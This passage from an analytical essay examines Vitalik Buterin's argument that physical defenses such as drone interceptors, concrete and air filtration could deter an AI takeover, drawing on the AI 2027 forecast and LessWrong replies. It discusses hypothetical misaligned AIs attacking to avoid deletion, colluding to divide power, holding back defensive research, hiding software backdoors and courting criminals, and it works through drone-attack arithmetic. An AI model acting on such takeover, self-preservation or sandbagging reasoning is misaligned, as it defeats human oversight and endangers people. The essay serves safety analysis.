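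Most of his essay is about disease, hacking and persuasion. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warning of infection by three, and stronger immunity by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop the spread of measles, one of the most contagious diseases known.

Buterin says very little about drones. He admits that his arguments about disease don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones, but he thinks such drones could not produce a sudden, clean victory, and that it is easier to see how both sides could defend against them. That seems plausible, since a building with screens and air filters would also keep out most flying machines of that size. But his view is an intuition, and the war in Ukraine provides no evidence about drones that small. They would be far harder to detect than a quadcopter, and people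 would still have to go outside sometimes.

He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage a powerful AI from attacking at all, so his case doesn't require people to win cleanly. How well this works depends on how much the AI has to lose. Suppose it expects to achieve 90 percent of its goals without fighting, all of them if an attack succeeds, and none if an attack fails. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 90 percent, so defenses that reduced that chance from 99 to 80 percent would deter it. An AI that expects its developers to delete it next month has nothing to lose and might attack with a 5 percent chance of success.

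The AI in the forecast delays its attack unusually long to be nearly certain of winning. Better defenses would probably make it wait even longer. People would then have more time to discover its real goals, but the AI would also have more robots.

Buterin sets three conditions for physical defense to succeed. First, local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, including defense against drones, and the leading AI must not control all of them. Second, the leading AI must be unable to hack every country's defenses at once. Third, it must be unable to persuade people that they don't need defenses. He thinks the first condition could fail if governments all depend on one company, or hold if they combine local technology with open-source designs.

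He also wants to put more effort into making people harder to hurt, which he calls "armor the sheep", and less into hunting for attackers. A misaligned AI could do great damage if it took over a worldwide system of surveillance and armed force, but it couldn't turn a concrete roof against the people under it.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it in comments. He prefers armor where it is possible but thinks it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody could make everyone wear body armor. Drone defense has the same problem, since a country can put its transformers under concrete but not its street markets.

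### Whether six months matters

Buterin's argument requires a second AI that is nearly as capable as the attacker and on the side of people. Kokotajlo doubts there will be one. He expects the leading companies to buy, join or crush their competitors, and he thinks even a six-month lead is probably too big for the weaker AI to defend against. The stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed, or sabotage the weaker one's defenses.

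He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that an AI takeover and new physical infrastructure would both take years, so a six-month delay "seems fine". He also saw this as a reason not to merge all the leading projects into one, because if only one company makes its AI trustworthy, that AI could still protect people from the others.

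Kokotajlo and Davidson may disagree partly because they have different kinds of progress in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI research, such as computing power, from limits on changing the economy, such as the time it takes to build factories. At one point in the forecast, AIs make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. At that rate, a six-month lead would amount to 26 years of progress.

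Factories speed up much less. In the forecast, the robot economy would double in about a year if it had to grow without the human economy's help. At that rate, an AI with a six-month head start would have about 41 percent more robots than its rival. If that raised the number of drones attacking a site from 100 to 141, and the site had 500 interceptors that each succeed 60 percent of the time, the number of drones that get through would rise from about one to between five and six by Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. That increase is serious, but a well-built site might survive it.

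Davidson's argument fails if robots can multiply much faster. With a doubling time of one month, the same six-month head start would give the attacker 64 times as many machines. The forecast includes a guess that robots might eventually double within weeks. The argument also fails if the leading AI can avoid the slow step, for example by using a pathogen or hacking its rival's interceptors. A six-month lag therefore seems survivable if the two sides compete only by building drones, but perhaps not if the attacker can also use other methods.

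Recent competition among AI companies gives some support to Buterin. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from Kokotajlo's group, notes that several companies seemed to be close to the lead at the start of 2026, and therefore puts two American rivals only a month behind the leader. If the race stays that close, the second premise is fairly safe with regard to the rival AIs' abilities, but this doesn't show that any of them would be trustworthy.

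### Whether the defenses would be ready

Slow construction is a problem for defenders too, as Ukraine found with its transformer shelters. Buterin admits that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short schedule in today's world. But he argues that the forecast assumes technology that would make them much easier, so it should assume defenders can use that technology too.

That may be true of what defenders could build, but people often don't build the defenses they could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked in the same discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before those delusions appeared. He added that the Covid pandemic had not led governments to shut down risky virus research, let alone invest heavily in defenses.

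The history of drone defense mostly supports Yudkowsky. American stadiums asked for protection for years before Congress let local police stop drones, and Ukraine did not field faster interceptors until jet-powered drones had been attacking it for months. An AI planning a single attack would not give defenders that much time to learn.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that there would be more time to build defenses if powerful AI arrived later. The AI Futures Project says that when it published its forecast, 2027 was its single most likely year for superhuman AI, not its median estimate.

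### Defenses designed by the attacker

Buterin pictures one AI attacking and another defending. Abram Demski, a researcher who joined the discussion, pointed out that in the forecast all the best AIs are allies, and they would develop the defensive technology. If an invention threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a bad version. Hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, because they would train their AIs on similar data with similar methods.

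Davidson thought people might notice if an AI was holding back. A company's employees don't want to die, so they could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of this. The company could then train the AI to stop, which might even remove its hidden goals. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't make this much effort and that the benefit was unclear.

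Kokotajlo answered by comparing the situation to OpenAI's. Outside experts could list the ten best ways for the company to avoid gathering too much power, and it would quite possibly be doing none of them, yet people would not agree that this proved bad intentions. A misaligned AI could likewise spend heavily on impressive defensive projects while leaving out the few that would stop it. Some employees would become suspicious, but too few to get it shut down.

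The researcher Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison understated the employees' power. A few charities could not change OpenAI's behavior, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could, and a company united against its own AI would be more like that larger coalition. Kokotajlo agreed that this situation would be different. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI while a few junior employees worried about it.

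So they disagree mainly about how suspicious the people in charge would be beforehand. Drone defense is one of the easier fields for acting on suspicion, because engineers can fire an AI-designed interceptor at real drones and compare it with a human design. If the AI's design hits 60 percent of its targets and the human design hits 80 percent, the AI has either made a mistake or held back.

Such a test, like a trial run of a robot's software update, would miss instructions that stay inactive until later. A much more capable AI might also hide those instructions from inspectors. Nets, concrete and hand-operated guns have no software that could contain hidden instructions, but an AI could still recommend too few of these defenses or put them in the wrong places.

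### Whether the AIs would work together

Giving each part of the defense to a different AI protects people only if the AIs don't cooperate against them. Finnveden thinks that if several superintelligences were all misaligned, they would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide what they won.

Another commenter suggested that an AI might do better by betraying the other AIs. If three AIs took over, each might get a third of everything, but people might offer 80 percent to one that helped them. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither check nor enforce such a bargain, so the AI would break it as soon as it no longer needed them.

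Davidson was more optimistic because a single AI that sided with people could expose all the rest. People can also make believable promises through courts and contracts, while an AI planning a coup has already shown its partners that it lies and breaks rules. Finnveden supports offering deals but doesn't expect them to be reliable. He doubts that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, and he thinks that beyond some level of AI ability, people might not be able to tell which AI's accusations were true.

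The AI Futures Project's scenario has elements of both views. In it, a misaligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese AI cooperate because neither can win alone. The American AI spreads copies of itself around the world, and more than a dozen countries start using it. Many let it direct drone swarms and cruise missiles, and it hides backdoors in the military software of others. Even so, the two AIs estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over, and most of that chance depends on turning people against one another.

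An Iranian drone swarm then hits an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates. (Iranian drones actually hit data centers there in March 2026, after the group published the story.) The United States strikes back but avoids a wider war. The misaligned AIs decide to negotiate with a third AI, which is on America's side, and they get three quarters of outer space while people keep the Earth.

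The 10 percent figure comes from a story, so it isn't evidence about real odds. The story is useful for its account of why the AIs bargained. They controlled only some of the world's weapons, and a strong rival was catching up. Physical defense could add to the pressure to bargain, but in the story most of it came from diplomatic restraint and the rival's computing power.

Finnveden also doubts that local police forces with their own AIs could resist a national army run by another AI. Different companies could instead supply the AI for different military units, so that no single AI commanded them all. Kokotajlo expects the United States to reject this because it would slow the country down in a race with China, and because officials would by then already believe their AI was safe. Even if the government did it, the AIs might cooperate with each other, so it would be wise to keep some units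 able to fight without AI.

### Whether one weak spot ruins everything

Some critics think a single gap could make every layer of defense useless, even though the layers are supposed to cover for one another. In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, the host asked Buterin about an argument by the computer scientist Wei Dai. In Dai's view, AI would speed up research in every field, and people would need to be lucky in all of them, because even one that favored attackers strongly enough might cause human extinction.

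In a stricter version of the argument, the whole defense fails if an attacker wins in one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. This is true by definition, because "sufficient" means that nothing else could stop the attacker. The dispute is therefore over whether any such domain exists.

Buterin replied that strong defense in some domains can compensate for weak defense in others. He gave the example of cannons, which favored attackers and made castles useless, though it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He conceded that the transition could be rough. The changes in his example also took generations and left most people alive to adapt, whereas a global pathogen might not.

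Whether one defense can make up for the failure of another depends on whether the attacker has to get past both. If an AI has to hack a robot fleet, then get past the interceptors, and then break through concrete, each obstacle lowers its chance of success. With an independent 50 percent chance at each step, it succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. If the defenders' computer security fails completely, the other two obstacles still limit its chance to 25 percent.

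The result is different if the AI can choose among separate routes. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of winning with drones, 10 percent with a pathogen and 10 percent by hacking. If it can try all three, its total chance is about 27 percent. Spending heavily on drone defense might cut its chance with drones to 1 percent, but the total would only fall to about 20 percent. If the AI could try just one route, it would choose the pathogen or hacking, and its chance would still be 10 percent.

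This is a strong reason not to rely on drone defense alone. Drone defense still has some value because the routes are partly connected. The AI in the forecast needed robots before it would risk using a pathogen. Good computer security would also protect interceptors and delivery robots, and Buterin said in the interview that fixing computer security would weaken every takeover scenario that involves hacking.

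### What the law allows a defensive AI to do

The AI Futures Project counts the ability to break any law among the advantages of misaligned AIs, since a defensive AI's owners are liable for what it does. In its scenario, the escaped AI helps criminal gangs so that governments will want its help in fighting crime. The trustworthy AI would either never consider such a plan or ask for permission first, which takes time.

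The limits on a defensive AI depend on who runs it. An American security company isn't legally allowed to stop a drone, even over its client's site. Trained police are allowed to, but only in their own jurisdiction. An army can act abroad, where the attacker's servers may be, but bombing another country's data center could start a war.

None of them would have clear grounds to act against an AI that hadn't broken a law. The AI in the forecast mostly follows the rules until 2030 and breaks the law only when it is very sure nobody will find out. It gets its factories and weapons through ordinary lobbying and government decisions.

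Following the law slows a defender's individual actions, but it can also give defenders far more resources, many of which an outlaw AI has to steal or fake. Defenders can raise taxes, hire staff openly, inspect buildings and ask other governments for help. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American president uses an existing law to transfer most of one company's computing power to a more trustworthy competitor, whose AI then overtakes the escaped AI.

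Governments could reduce the delay by giving permission in advance, as a commander can for automatic fire. For example, they might agree with neighboring countries on how to shut down servers that an escaped AI is using. Broad exemptions are more dangerous. In the forecast, the misaligned AI gained its robot factories because two governments waived their rules to defend themselves faster. If officials can't tell which AI is trustworthy, a law meant to lift the limits on a defensive AI may lift them on a misaligned one.

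Buterin raised a related worry in the 80,000 Hours interview. People may develop a weapon to help one side in a war they care about, and a year later someone else may use it in a very different war. The same could happen with an interceptor that finds and hits moving targets without a pilot.

### Three attackers

How well the premises hold depends heavily on whether the attacker is a terrorist group with autonomous drones, a weak AI that strikes early, or an AI that already runs armies and factories.

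| Premise | Terrorist group | Weak AI that strikes early | AI that runs armies and factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs machines to win | Yes, for this kind of attack | Partly, since it can also hack and hire people | Yes, but mainly to replace workers |
| Defenders have comparable AI | Yes | Probably | Only if a trustworthy rival exists |
| Defenses are ready in time | At the most important sites | At the most important sites | Doubtful |
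| It doesn't control the defenses | Yes | Mostly, unless it hacks them | No |
| Defenses keep pace | Usually, after a delay | Probably, if the first strike fails | No |

Suppose a terrorist group buys 40 autonomous FPV drones for $20,000 and launches them at a power station. If the defenders can try twice to stop each drone, and each try works 60 percent of the time, about six get through. Nets and concrete might stop most of those. If the group attacks an unguarded market instead, all 40 reach it and many people may die.

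Either way, the group can't take over a country with 40 drones. The government still functions afterward, and the police can look for whoever bought the drones. Physical defense is strong enough here to prevent a national catastrophe, though not to protect every crowd. The result would change if a state supplied thousands of drones, or if the group used a pathogen.

Suppose the weak AI learns that its developers will replace it next month. It hacks a few hundred delivery robots, pays strangers to launch drones at substations, and tries to shut down communications. It could cause deaths and long power cuts. But it needs electricity and working servers, so an attack that did enough damage might shut down the AI itself.

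Against a misaligned AI, defenders have to keep enough of the government, the grid and the phone network running to find the AI's servers and switch them off. They can do this without stopping every drone or robot. Concrete shelters, spare transformers, local guns and manual power cutoffs would all give them more time, and AIs from other companies could help with the search. Deterrence would not work, because the AI has nothing to lose.

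Physical defense probably makes more difference against a misaligned AI than against other attackers. The main risks are that the AI hacks many defenses at once, or that it has already put copies of itself in countries that refuse to shut them down. In the second case, the defenders might survive the first attack but face another from an AI that had learned from its failure.

The third AI already commands the army and makes a million robots a month, as in the forecast. If one in ten were an armed drone, it would make 100,000 drones a month. At five interceptors per drone, countering one month's output would take 500,000 interceptors, which Ukraine's manufacturers, at 1,000 a day, would need 500 days to make. In that time the AI would build another 1.6 million drones, even without expanding its factories. It might also run the factories that make the interceptors.

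Another country could keep its own defenses and still lose. Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's measures might prevent an instant, total victory, and he suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one in the forecast. But he points out that France would have to not only protect its power grid from hacking but also defeat an army of robots built in American and Chinese factories.

Some defenses that the AI doesn't control might still make it hesitate or negotiate, as the AIs did in the newer scenario. These defenses would need their own crews and supplies, and they would have to be in place before the government handed over its army. In the forecast, the handover happens in 2028, two years before the attack. By 2029 in the forecast, the best defense against insect-sized drones is a flock of other drones, which the AIs also control.
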